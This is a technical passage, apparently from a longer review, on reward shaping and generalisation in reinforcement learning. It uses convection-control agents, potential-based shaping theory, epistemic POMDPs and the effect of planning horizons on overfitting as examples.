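A trained controller no longer uses its reward, so the shaped reward can help at a new Rayleigh number only through the policy it produced in training. Perhaps any agent that merges cells can also do so in a somewhat more chaotic flow, and shaping matters because it helps an agent discover merging. Or perhaps training with the cell-distance term produces a more robust way of merging, and only this way still works in the more chaotic flow.

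The behaviour of the uninformed agent trained at 10⁴ supports the first possibility. Its reward contained nothing about cells, yet it consistently merged them at 10⁵, which the uninformed agent trained at 10⁵ never did. The reverse test also supports it. Merging is easy enough to learn from the task reward alone at 10⁴, but when the researchers ran the uninformed agent from 10⁵ there, it kept its existing strategy and did not merge the cells. The domain-informed agent trained at 10⁶, whose reward encouraged merging but which seldom managed it, also gained little over an uninformed agent.

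The uninformed agent trained at a Rayleigh number (Ra) of 10⁴ failed at 10⁶, while the domain-informed agent trained at 10⁵ succeeded. Reward shaping may explain the difference, but the uninformed agent also faced a hundredfold increase in Ra, compared with a tenfold increase for the domain-informed agent. Training a domain-informed agent at 10⁴ and running it at 10⁶ would help separate the two explanations. If it succeeded, the cell-distance term would probably be doing more than helping the agent find the strategy. At 10⁴, merged cells sometimes split again under the uninformed agent but not under the domain-informed one, which is some reason to expect this result.

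There is some physical reason to expect a strategy to work at a moderately different Ra from the one it was trained on. Cavallazzi and colleagues estimate that raising Ra eightfold from 10⁴ thins the layer of fluid next to the plate by only about a quarter. The delay before the flow responds to a heater then changes little in the simulation's time units, so the same timing of actions should still work. They expect trouble once the flow fluctuates about as fast as the controller acts.

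They also warn against comparing different Rayleigh numbers too freely. In their layer, the same eightfold increase took the uncontrolled flow from two cells to one, so there were no longer two cells to merge. The two studies by Straat and colleagues evidently had mostly two-cell flows at 10⁵, since the uninformed agent kept heating between two cells. But the number of merged episodes is informative only alongside the number of uncontrolled flows that also end up with one cell.

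Outside these two studies, learned strategies have also carried over to new conditions without any domain-informed reward. Becktepe and colleagues trained agents to reduce drag in a small turbulent channel and ran them in one twice as long and twice as deep. The agents did about as well there as a standard hand-designed rule and much better than agents trained directly in the large channel. *Deep reinforcement learning control unlocks enhanced heat transfer in turbulent convection* describes a learned controller with the opposite aim, which increased heat transfer by up to 38.5%. A simple rule distilled from the controller's strategy also worked at higher Rayleigh numbers, without the network or the reward.

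### Stuck agents and overfitted agents

The uninformed agent trained at 10⁵ seems stuck in a local optimum rather than overfitted, since the agent trained at 10⁴ scored higher at 10⁵ with the same kind of network and the same sensors. A local optimum requires the agent from 10⁴ to be better on the training flows, whereas an overfitted agent would have beaten it on those flows. The first study reports results on test flows, but both sets come from the same procedure, so the ranking is probably the same.

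The same argument applies to the shaped reward at 10⁶. A policy trained at 10⁵ merged the cells when run at 10⁶, while the agent trained at 10⁶ mostly failed to merge them, even with a reward for merging. Shaping made the better strategy easier to find at 10⁵, but not easy enough at 10⁶.

An agent can fail at a distant Rayleigh number without having overfitted. The uninformed agent trained at 10⁴ may have learned a sound strategy that stops working somewhere between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Showing that it overfitted would require evidence that its performance at 10⁶ stalled or declined while its performance at 10⁴ was still improving.

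The trap may be partly due to PPO. Becktepe and colleagues ran several algorithms on almost the same problem with only the task reward, using five training runs for each algorithm and ten test episodes with separate starting flows. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses old experience and rewards varied behaviour, while TD-MPC learns a model of the system and uses it to plan ahead. For the same flow, the benchmark's Rayleigh numbers are eight times those in the two convection studies, because the benchmark uses the full depth of the layer as its unit of length and the studies use half. The table gives the converted values.

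| Reduction in Nu on test flows | Ra = 10⁴ | Ra = 5×10⁴ | Ra = 10⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD rule | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| PPO | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| SAC | 15% | 18% | 14% |
| TD-MPC | 32% | 22% | 16% |

PPO stayed within about one percentage point of the PD rule at all three levels. This is consistent with PPO being stuck in that rule's strategy, but similar scores do not prove similar strategies. TD-MPC roughly doubled the reduction at 10⁴ and quadrupled it at 10⁵, so an agent could find better policies from the task reward without a hint about cells. Slow learning probably explains some of PPO's shortfall, since it trained on only 50,000 actions, an eighth of what it had in the first study, where it reached 33% at 10⁴ and 15% at 10⁵.

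### How far the results can be trusted

The small number of test flows is one limitation. Even if an agent merges the cells in all 12 episodes, its true success rate could be as low as 78%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

The number of training runs matters more. The first study does not say how many times the researchers trained each agent, and its reported spreads describe variation between test flows, not between agents trained the same way with different random numbers. Cavallazzi and colleagues trained one configuration three times and found late-episode values of Nu between 1.83 and 2.11, against 2.48 without control. The reduction therefore ranged from 15% to 26% through chance in training alone. Their test of the best saved versions gave a narrower spread, but the agent from one run reorganised the flow before time 50, while the agent from another held it near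 its earlier state until about 150.

With variation this large, a modest advantage for a transferred agent over one trained directly under the test conditions could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the contrast between agents that consistently merge cells and agents that never do, but confirming it still requires several training runs for each reward and Rayleigh number. An agent trained without shaping may learn to merge cells at 10⁵ by chance in a single run.

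Both studies also changed only the Rayleigh number, keeping the same fluid, layer width and heaters. The flow was two-dimensional, and there was no sensor noise. The same four researchers wrote both studies, and one of them, Sebastian Peitz, also co-authored the benchmark. Cavallazzi and colleagues work independently of this group, but they trained and tested their convection-reducing agents at Ra = 10⁴ from a single starting flow, so their results cannot confirm either kind of generalisation.

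## How can an extra reward term change what an agent learns?

An extra reward term can change which policy gets the most reward, so that even a perfect learner would behave differently. It can also make the best policy easier to find without changing it. The cell-distance term in the convection studies may have both changed the best policy and made it easier to find. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of shaping that never changes the best policy, so it is a useful standard of comparison.

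### Rewards that cancel out

The designer first gives each state s a score Φ(s), the state's potential. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Φ can be any bounded function of the state. A badly chosen one may slow the agent down, but it does not change which policies are best.

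To prove this, add up the extra rewards along one run, discounting each step by another factor of γ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so on down the line. After N steps only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. Klassen (2016) adds in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. The argument also covers policies that observe only part of the state, so the heater's potential could use the floor temperature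 without changing the order of policies that work without a floor sensor.

When runs end, shaping can change which policy is best, because γᴺ·Φ(s_N) is left over and the policy can influence the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first earns a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0 in the state before, the shaped reward is 109.9 for entering the first and 990 for entering the second, so the agent learns to go to the wrong one. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, even if only a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

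*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Apart from potential-based shaping and multiplying the task reward by a positive number, any change to the reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. For a single known task, more changes are safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set. For example, a small bonus is safe if the best policy is ahead by more than the bonus can make up. Whether this holds depends on the dynamics, so a bonus that is safe at one Rayleigh number may not be safe at another, whereas potential-based shaping is safe at all of them.

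### Paying for progress or for the result

A designer could make the cell-distance term potential-based by setting Φ = −celldist/π. Two fully separated cells then have a potential of −1, and a single cell has 0. With γ = 0.99, each step spent fully separated earns 0.99·(−1) + 1 = 0.01. Merging the cells in a single step, if that were possible, would earn 0.99·0 + 1 = 1, and nothing afterwards. Staying separated forever earns 0.01·(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01·100 = 1, so both behaviours earn the same total.

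The table adds two more behaviours. It also compares the totals with those from the additive term used in the convection studies, 1 − celldist/π, before multiplication by its weight α.

| Behaviour | Potential-based reward at each step | Potential-based total | Additive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay fully separated | 0.01 every step | 1 | 0 |
| Move halfway together and stay there | 0.505, then 0.005 every step | 1 | 50 |
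| Merge and stay merged | 1, then 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Merge, then split on the next step | 1, then −0.99, then 0.01 every step | 1 | 1 |

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the difference as one between paying for the value of Φ and paying for an improvement in it.

The totals in the table assume that the run never ends. The convection episodes stop after 200 actions, when an agent that keeps the cells apart has collected only 0.87 of its potential-based reward. This would give merging an unintended advantage of 0.13. Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, which raises the last step's reward from 0.01 to 1 and brings the total back to 1.

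The additive term has a weight of 0.25 in the main convection results, so a permanent merge adds up to 25 to the return. At Ra = 10⁵, a steady one-cell flow would score higher under the shaped reward than the uninformed agent's two-cell result as long as its Nu stayed below about 8.2, which is 19% above the uncontrolled value. No such increase happened, but the additive term could have changed which policy was optimal. Straat and colleagues did not report training an agent on a potential-based version, which would have helped to show how much of the effect came from easier learning.

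Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) write in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly design their extra reward terms by hand, accepting that these may bias the result.

### Shaping as a first guess

A term that adds the same total to every policy's return can help only an agent that cannot measure expected returns exactly. In DeWeese and Qu's two-state example, a potential would shift the whole cost curve by a constant and leave the trap just as deep.

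Real agents work with estimates, though, and these are poor early in training. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out how the potential affects them in Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects one entry by a fraction of the error

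r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions available in the new state. Consider one agent that receives the shaping reward F, and a second agent that does not, but whose table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. In the second agent's error, the added values contribute γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is exactly F. Given the same experience, both agents therefore make the same corrections, and their tables always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect the choice between actions under the usual selection rules. Potential-based shaping is thus equivalent to a first guess at how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects that guess.

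By the same algebra, a PPO agent with potential-based shaping learns like an uninformed agent that has Φ added to its value network's output. Shaping can help because PPO relies partly on the value network, whose estimates are poor early in training. If PPO compared actions only by their complete returns, Φ would cancel out of every comparison between two actions in the same state.

The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, which is the expected return from it under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of zero and all worse actions have a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But the designer would already have to know the solution, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out. Domain knowledge can supply an approximation. Klassen describes one from the original paper, for a grid in which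 the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and each move goes in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random one otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed.

A potential also has to be large enough. In the rough calculation for Ra = 10⁴, a merge takes 40 actions, during which the agent gives up the two-cell strategy's task reward of 0.21 per step. The best possible return is then about 22 starting from two separated cells and 33 starting from a single cell. A good potential should therefore rise by about 11 during the merge, which suggests Φ = −11·celldist/π. The agent then gets about 0.27 more shaping reward per step by merging than by keeping the cells where they are, which outweighs the 0.21 it gives up. With Φ = −celldist/π, it gets only 0.025 more per step, so merging is still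 worthwhile only if the agent takes rewards far in the future into account.

Even an ideal potential can fail if the agent's starting Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning agents to cross a 25 by 25 grid from corner to corner, using the true state values as the potential. The agents did not converge within 100,000 steps when all Q-values started at 1 or at −1. High starting values make every action look disappointing when first tried, so the agent has to try them all, while low ones make the first action it tries look good even if it is poor. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 converged quickly but took much longer to settle, and moving the starting value by 0.01 solved that problem.

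Müller and Kudenko derive a simple condition for this. If every Q-value starts at q₀, trying an action for the first time raises its estimate only if

r + F > (1 − γ)·q₀

The designer can satisfy this more often by adding a constant to the potential, which shifts F by the same amount on every step except the last and leaves the preferences between states unchanged. For example, with q₀ = 0 and the task reward left out, the cell-merging potential Φ = −celldist/π gives an agent 0.01 per step for leaving the cells fully separated, so doing nothing looks worthwhile at first. With Φ = 1 − celldist/π, the agent earns nothing for leaving them fully separated and loses 0.01 per step once they have merged.

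When the potential varies continuously, no constant gives every shaping reward the right sign. With Φ = 1 − celldist/π, an agent that has half-merged the cells and brings them closer by less than 0.5% of the largest possible distance gets a small negative reward. These errors cancel out in the full return, but they can mislead an agent whose estimates are still poor. Scaling the potential up doesn't always work either. In tasks with a goal, the potential drops to zero on arrival, so if it was too high just before, reaching the goal looks like a loss.

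Wiewiora notes that if the Q-values start too low in a task with a goal, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. With optimistic starting values and deterministic dynamics, the time is only polynomial.

### Consequences for unseen conditions

Potential-based shaping can therefore affect generalisation only by changing how the agent learns. If an algorithm reliably finds the single best policy, agents trained with and without shaping end up with the same policy and generalise equally well. If the algorithm is less reliable, shaping can influence where the agent explores, whether it escapes from a local optimum, and which of several almost equally good policies it settles on.

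That last effect could matter in the convection problem. Agents trained with and without shaping cut heat transport about equally at Ra = 10⁵, but merging was the strategy that carried over to 10⁶. A shaping term that makes agents more likely to learn merging could therefore make a large difference at 10⁶ without noticeably worsening control at 10⁵.

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the order of policies under the training conditions, but the best policy there may be overfitted. In the invented heater scores, the fixed timetable finished 0.04 ahead of the adaptive policy in the training rooms but far behind it elsewhere. Potential-based shaping preserves that lead, so an agent that trains for long enough may still end up with the timetable. An additive hint can reverse the order. At α = 0.25, the adaptive policy comes out ahead if it keeps the floor, on average,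 at least 1.2 °C closer to the recommended 26 °C than the timetable does. Moving the optimum helps here because the engineer does not want the best policy for five particular rooms, though it is usually considered a risk because an agent may exploit the extra term.

A designer can also add a hint early on and then remove it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, let advice of any form bias the agent's choices at first and gradually reduce the bias to zero. In their experiments, agents learned faster from good advice and still reached the optimal policy after misleading advice. They developed this method after finding that an earlier one, which converted arbitrary advice into a changing potential, could alter the optimal policy. When they corrected that error, good advice no longer made learning faster.

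Fading out the cell-distance term would also be informative for convection. If the agent kept merging the cells after α reached zero, merging would probably be at least a local optimum of the task reward. If it went back to heating between the cells, the cell-distance term had probably been sustaining the merging.

### When shaping saves samples

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates two theoretical questions: when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, and when the shaped task is easier to solve. Ng and colleagues' theorem answers the first question for potential-based shaping. There is much less theory on the second, though Gupta and colleagues provide some.

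One approach assumes that the designer can supply a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's value, meaning the best return available from it, and a factor β such that the true value is never more than β·Ṽ(s). The algorithm is a version of UCBVI, which counts how often it has tried each action and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Ṽ scales this bonus, so the agent explores less promising states less. The algorithm also caps its own estimate of each state's value at β·Ṽ(s). Suppose that Ṽ is 2 at the entrance to one corridor of a maze and β is 1.5. The corridor cannot be worth more than 3, so an agent that already knows a route worth 5 has no reason to explore it.

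The result is a bound on regret, which is the total return the agent loses during training because it does not follow the best policy from the start. Up to constant factors, the regret after T episodes is at most a term that grows with the logarithm of T plus the usual UCBVI bound, which grows with √T, applied only to the states that the hint could not rule out. In the paper's maze example, the agent starts in the middle and a good hint rules out half the maze. A vague hint, with a large β, rules out very little. The bound does not apply directly to the convection agents, because PPO keeps no visit counts and their hint is added to the reward instead of being used as a cap.

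Learning from fewer samples also does not necessarily help an agent generalise. Regret compares the agent with the best policy in the environment it trains in, so the bound does not cover a second maze. The agent could even perform worse there because it explored less during training. If the goal moves to the half of the maze that the hint ruled out, the domain-informed agent has little experience of that half, unlike an agent that explored the whole maze. Faster learning can still help generalisation indirectly, because researchers can use the simulation time they save to train the agent in a wider range of conditions.

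### Better rewards for limited agents

Another line of research drops the requirement that the shaped reward have the same optimum as the task reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) starts with a particular learning agent, a set of environments it might face, and a measure of its performance, called fitness. The optimal reward is the one that gives the highest average fitness across those environments when the agent learns from it, and finding it is called the optimal reward problem. Fitness plays the role of the task reward, but the agent does not have to learn from it directly.

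In one experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps in a 6 by 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between environments. The animal's fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.01 to an animal that was only hungry and −0.05 to one that was also thirsty. The size of this difference mattered, because agents with a much stronger incentive to drink did not eat often enough. The penalty is useful in every environment because thirst always prevents eating, but the animal still has to learn where the food and water are. Given enough time, Q-learning would find the best policy from a reward for eating alone, so the penalty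 helps only because the animal's life is short.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that limits of this kind explain why a different reward can help. In one experiment, an agent searches for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent plans far ahead, but it cannot see a worm until it reaches it, and it does not remember which corridors it has just searched. The researchers added a reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so actions it has not taken there recently earn more. They then searched for the best weights on the original reward and the added one.

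| Agent | Worms eaten per step | Roughly one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 170 steps |
| Limited agent, best combined reward | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Agent that keeps track of searched corridors | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

The best combination gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the reward for variety a weight of 0.989. An agent that maximised this combined reward perfectly would not necessarily eat the most worms, but the limited agent ate thousands of times more worms with it than when it was rewarded only for eating.

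The benefit depends on how limited the agent is. In another experiment, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped a great deal at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference at a depth of 0, where the agent acted at random, or at 8 or more steps, where it could always plan as far as the worm. The convection results partly fit this pattern, because without any shaping, the planning algorithm TD-MPC did much better than PPO in the benchmark by Becktepe and colleagues.

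For a planner that looks d steps ahead, the telescoping sum means that a potential adds γᵈ·Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀) to each plan's score. Plans that end in a high-potential state therefore score better. Many planning programs already score a plan's last state in this way. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, show that for many planners a suitable reward can reproduce any such scoring rule, while some rewards produce behaviour that no such rule can. A designer who allows only potential-based terms may miss rewards that would help a limited agent more.

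The 2010 paper also tested whether a reward designed for one environment works in another. One environment had a dark room in which the agent could not tell two positions apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. In both, the agent's model of the world was wrong in one place, and the best rewards penalised prediction errors, which made the agent take a longer but more reliable route. In the windy environment, agents ate 0.0335 worms per step when rewarded only for eating, 0.0806 with the reward tuned for that environment, and 0.0782 with the one tuned for the dark room. In the dark room, both tuned rewards gave about 0.090, compared with 0.014 for eating alone. The researchers transferred only the reward, and each agent learned from scratch in the environment where it was tested, whereas the convection studies transferred the finished policy.

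## Why can training on the task reward alone lead to overfitting?

The task reward ranks policies only by their results in the training conditions. If there are few such conditions, different policies can earn almost the same reward in training but very different rewards elsewhere, so the agent may learn one that does poorly outside training. A long horizon can make this worse, because chance patterns in the training data then have more influence on the agent's choices. Adding a domain-informed term to the reward could help with both problems, though researchers have tested this remedy much less than they have tested the problems.

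### Nearly equal scores in training

Suppose the heater's controller trains on five clear winter days in a room with a large east-facing window. One possible policy leaves the floor at about 22 °C and lets the sun warm the room after 8 a.m. It uses the hour to predict sunshine, which works only because every training day was clear. Another policy runs the boiler before dawn until the air reaches 22.5 °C. It responds to the heat already stored in the room, so it keeps people warm in any weather.

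The scores below are invented. The hint is the heater's domain-informed term, 1 − |F − 26|/10, where F is the floor temperature. Its weight α is 0.25.

| Policy | Task reward, clear days | Task reward, overcast days | Average distance of floor from 26 °C in training | Shaped reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun policy | 0.32 | −0.10 | 4 °C | 0.39 |
| Floor policy | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1 °C | 0.45 |

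The sun policy burns slightly less gas on clear days, so an agent trained on the task reward alone would learn it. But if one day in five is overcast, that policy averages 0.24 over the winter, while the floor policy averages 0.30. Adding the hint gives the floor policy the higher reward in training, 0.75·0.30 + 0.25·0.9 = 0.45, compared with 0.75·0.32 + 0.25·0.6 = 0.39 for the sun policy. Because the task rewards are so close, any α above about 0.06 would be enough to put the floor policy ahead.

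More training days could also prevent this overfitting. The task reward favours the floor policy when more than one training day in twenty is overcast. But if each day independently has a 20% chance of being overcast, the probability that no training day is overcast is 33% (0.8⁵) for five days and about 1% for twenty.

Korkmaz names incomplete exploration as one cause of poor generalisation. More exploration would not help the heater, because an agent trained on five clear days can try every possible boiler schedule without encountering cloudy weather.

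The hint cannot separate two policies that do the same thing in every training condition, because a reward depends on states and actions. Suppose the air in the training room always reaches 22.5 °C at 5 a.m. A policy that stops the boiler at 22.5 °C and one that stops it at 5 a.m. then produce the same floor temperatures and receive the same hint, whatever its weight. Only more varied training, or a change to the network or its inputs, could make the agent more likely to learn the first policy.

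At Ra = 10⁵, merging the convection cells earned nearly the same task reward as heating between them, so the cell-distance term could favour merging.

### Uncertainty about new conditions

In the heater example, the agent mistakenly relied on a pattern that five days were too few to confirm. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that standard reinforcement learning makes this mistake systematically, because it looks for the best policy in the training conditions and ignores how little can be learned from them about other conditions.

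They illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so following the map is the best policy in training. In new zoos, it will misread some maps. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would succeed 15 percentage points more often.

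The robot has all the information it needs because the map shows where the otters are. But its training does not determine how to read an unfamiliar map, so in practice the otters' location is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that limited training conditions turn a fully observed problem into a partly observed one.

Their formal argument starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment that might be the true one. Training rules out the environments that do not fit what the agent has experienced and leaves a distribution over the rest. Now imagine a game in which each episode takes place in one environment drawn from that distribution, and the agent does not know which. If the prior is right, a policy's average return in this game equals its expected return at test time. The policy that generalises best is therefore the best policy for a partly observed problem,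 which Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP. ("Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.)

The best policy for the game can look bad in every environment. Walking straight to the otters' enclosure is better than looking through windows, wherever the otters are. Looking is better only if the robot is unsure which enclosure holds them.

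Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its type. If it guesses wrong, it loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture. A right guess ends the episode. They trained an agent with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two simple variants performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels by elimination.

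Suppose the agent's first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit on the number of guesses, an agent that repeats a wrong answer forever loses 100 points on each picture it first gets wrong, or 10 points per picture on average. With ten possible labels, an agent that rules out each wrong label after trying it loses at most 9 points on each of those pictures, or at most 0.9 per picture on average.

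An agent needs memory to rule out labels it has already tried. Without memory, the best policy is generally random, and in this game it chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. If a picture is 80% likely to show a shirt and 20% likely to show a coat, the agent should guess "shirt" two times out of three. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it guesses "shirt" 80% of the time. If it always guesses "shirt", it never finishes when the picture shows a coat. The right amount of randomness depends on what the agent does not know, so a general bonus for random behaviour can still fail badly.

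The convection agents also had no memory, so they could not compare how the flow responded to their last few actions with how it had responded in training.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared PPO with their own algorithm on four video games that generate new levels. Their algorithm trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from the combined policy. With 200 training levels, it scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. When they cut the maze game to 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended lower than that of its random starting policy. The new algorithm avoided this decline while using the same reward.

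A domain-informed term could in principle supply information missing from the training conditions. If finding the otters earns 1 point, the map policy scores 1.00 in the training zoos and the window policy scores 0.95. A bonus of more than 0.05 for looking through windows makes the window policy the best one in training. To add this bonus, the designer needs to know only that maps are harder to read than windows. Potential-based shaping could not do this because it preserves the order of policies. Ghosh and colleagues did not test shaping, so this is an inference from their argument.

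### How a long horizon can cause overfitting

An agent can learn or plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that reflects the designer's goals. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that this can give a better policy even when the designer judges it by the original discount factor.

Suppose one action gives 1 point immediately, while a second gives nothing at first but has a 0.5% chance of leading to a state that gives 1 point on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second action is worth 0.005·99 ≈ 0.5 points, so the first is better. But if the agent has tried the second action only twice and reached the rewarding state once, it estimates the chance at 50% and the value at 49.5 points, and chooses that action from then on. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.5 makes the same wrong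 estimate of the chance, but values the second action at only 0.5 points and correctly chooses the first. However, if the true chance were 10%, the second action would be worth 9.9 points at the original discount factor, and the agent with the shorter horizon would probably miss it.

Jiang and colleagues express the same idea by counting policies. They keep the rewards fixed and count every policy that could be optimal under some rule for how one state leads to the next. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the count is one if each state has a single most rewarding action. Any policy that can be optimal at one discount factor can also be optimal at any larger one, so the count never falls as the horizon grows. For a large enough discount factor, it is at least |A|^(|S|−2), with |A| actions and |S| states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of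 the 1,024 possible policies. A long horizon thus acts like a flexible model in statistics, which can fit the noise in a small data set.

They also prove a bound on the loss. The agent observes n outcomes of every action in every state, estimates the dynamics from them, and plans with a discount factor γ that is no larger than the true one, γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

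(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first part is the price of short-sightedness, and it disappears when γ reaches γ_eval. The second part is the price of limited data. It grows with γ and shrinks as n increases, so the best γ usually lies in between and moves up with more data.

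The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9, 20 observations per action, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies included, the bound's two terms are about 90 and 117 times R_max. No policy can lose more than 100 times R_max, so the bound is uninformative for a problem this small.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions as data. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning averaged no more than about 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. In a related test, as the planning horizon grew, performance kept improving in the estimated model but improved and then declined in the true problem. This is the usual pattern of overfitting, with the horizon in place of training time.

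The effect also appeared in tree search, in which a planner simulates possible futures from the current state. In a task where a robot collects rocks, an intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the planner ran more simulations. In the small random problems, Jiang and colleagues could also choose a good discount factor by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and checking the policy against the rest.

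PPO does not estimate a model in this way, so the theory applies to the convection agents only by analogy. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) provides some closer evidence, from PPO agents trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors, from 0 to 0.98, and three levels of sensor noise. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon was best. With moderate noise, a shorter one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The tests used new random starts but did not change the physics.

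Their theory concerns what the agent can observe. They took 10,000 random problems with ten states and merged states until the agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The fewer states the agent could distinguish, the shorter the horizon it tended to need to find the best available policy. An agent that cannot distinguish any states has to choose the same action everywhere, so it gains nothing by planning ahead.

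In the zookeeper argument, limited training hides part of the problem, but this does not necessarily mean that the robot needs a shorter horizon. Lefebvre and Durand deal mainly with agents that cannot recover the missing information, whereas the zookeeper robot can recover it by looking through the windows. Looking takes time and the benefit comes later, so a horizon that is too short would make the robot guess.

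### Shortening the horizon with a hint

Lowering the discount factor alone would probably have made the convection agents worse. In the rough calculation for Ra = 10⁴, merging the cells takes 40 actions, during which the agent receives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 40 actions away counts for 1.5% of its value, so keeping two cells would always give the higher discounted return. A shorter horizon is safe only if the agent has some other signal that merging is beneficial.

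Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. Their method, HuRL, needs a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the long-term return available from each state. The agent then learns from

reshaped reward = r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′)

reshaped discount factor = λ·γ

where r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and leaves everything later to the heuristic. In between, the heuristic takes over part of the long-term return. The method allows λ to rise towards 1 during training, so that the agent relies on the hint early and on its own experience later.

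HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. An agent given the potential-based reward γ·h(s′) − h(s) and the smaller discount factor λγ would rank the actions in each state the same way as under HuRL. HuRL therefore differs from potential-based shaping in its shorter horizon.

A good heuristic h permits a short horizon because it already estimates the return beyond that horizon. The true long-term value of an action is r + γ·V(s′), where V(s′) is the best return available from the next state. In the reshaped problem, the value becomes r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′) + λ·γ·Ṽ(s′), where Ṽ is the best return in that problem. If h equals V, then Ṽ also equals V, and the two expressions agree for every λ, even 0. If h is wrong, a fraction 1 − λ of its error enters every decision.

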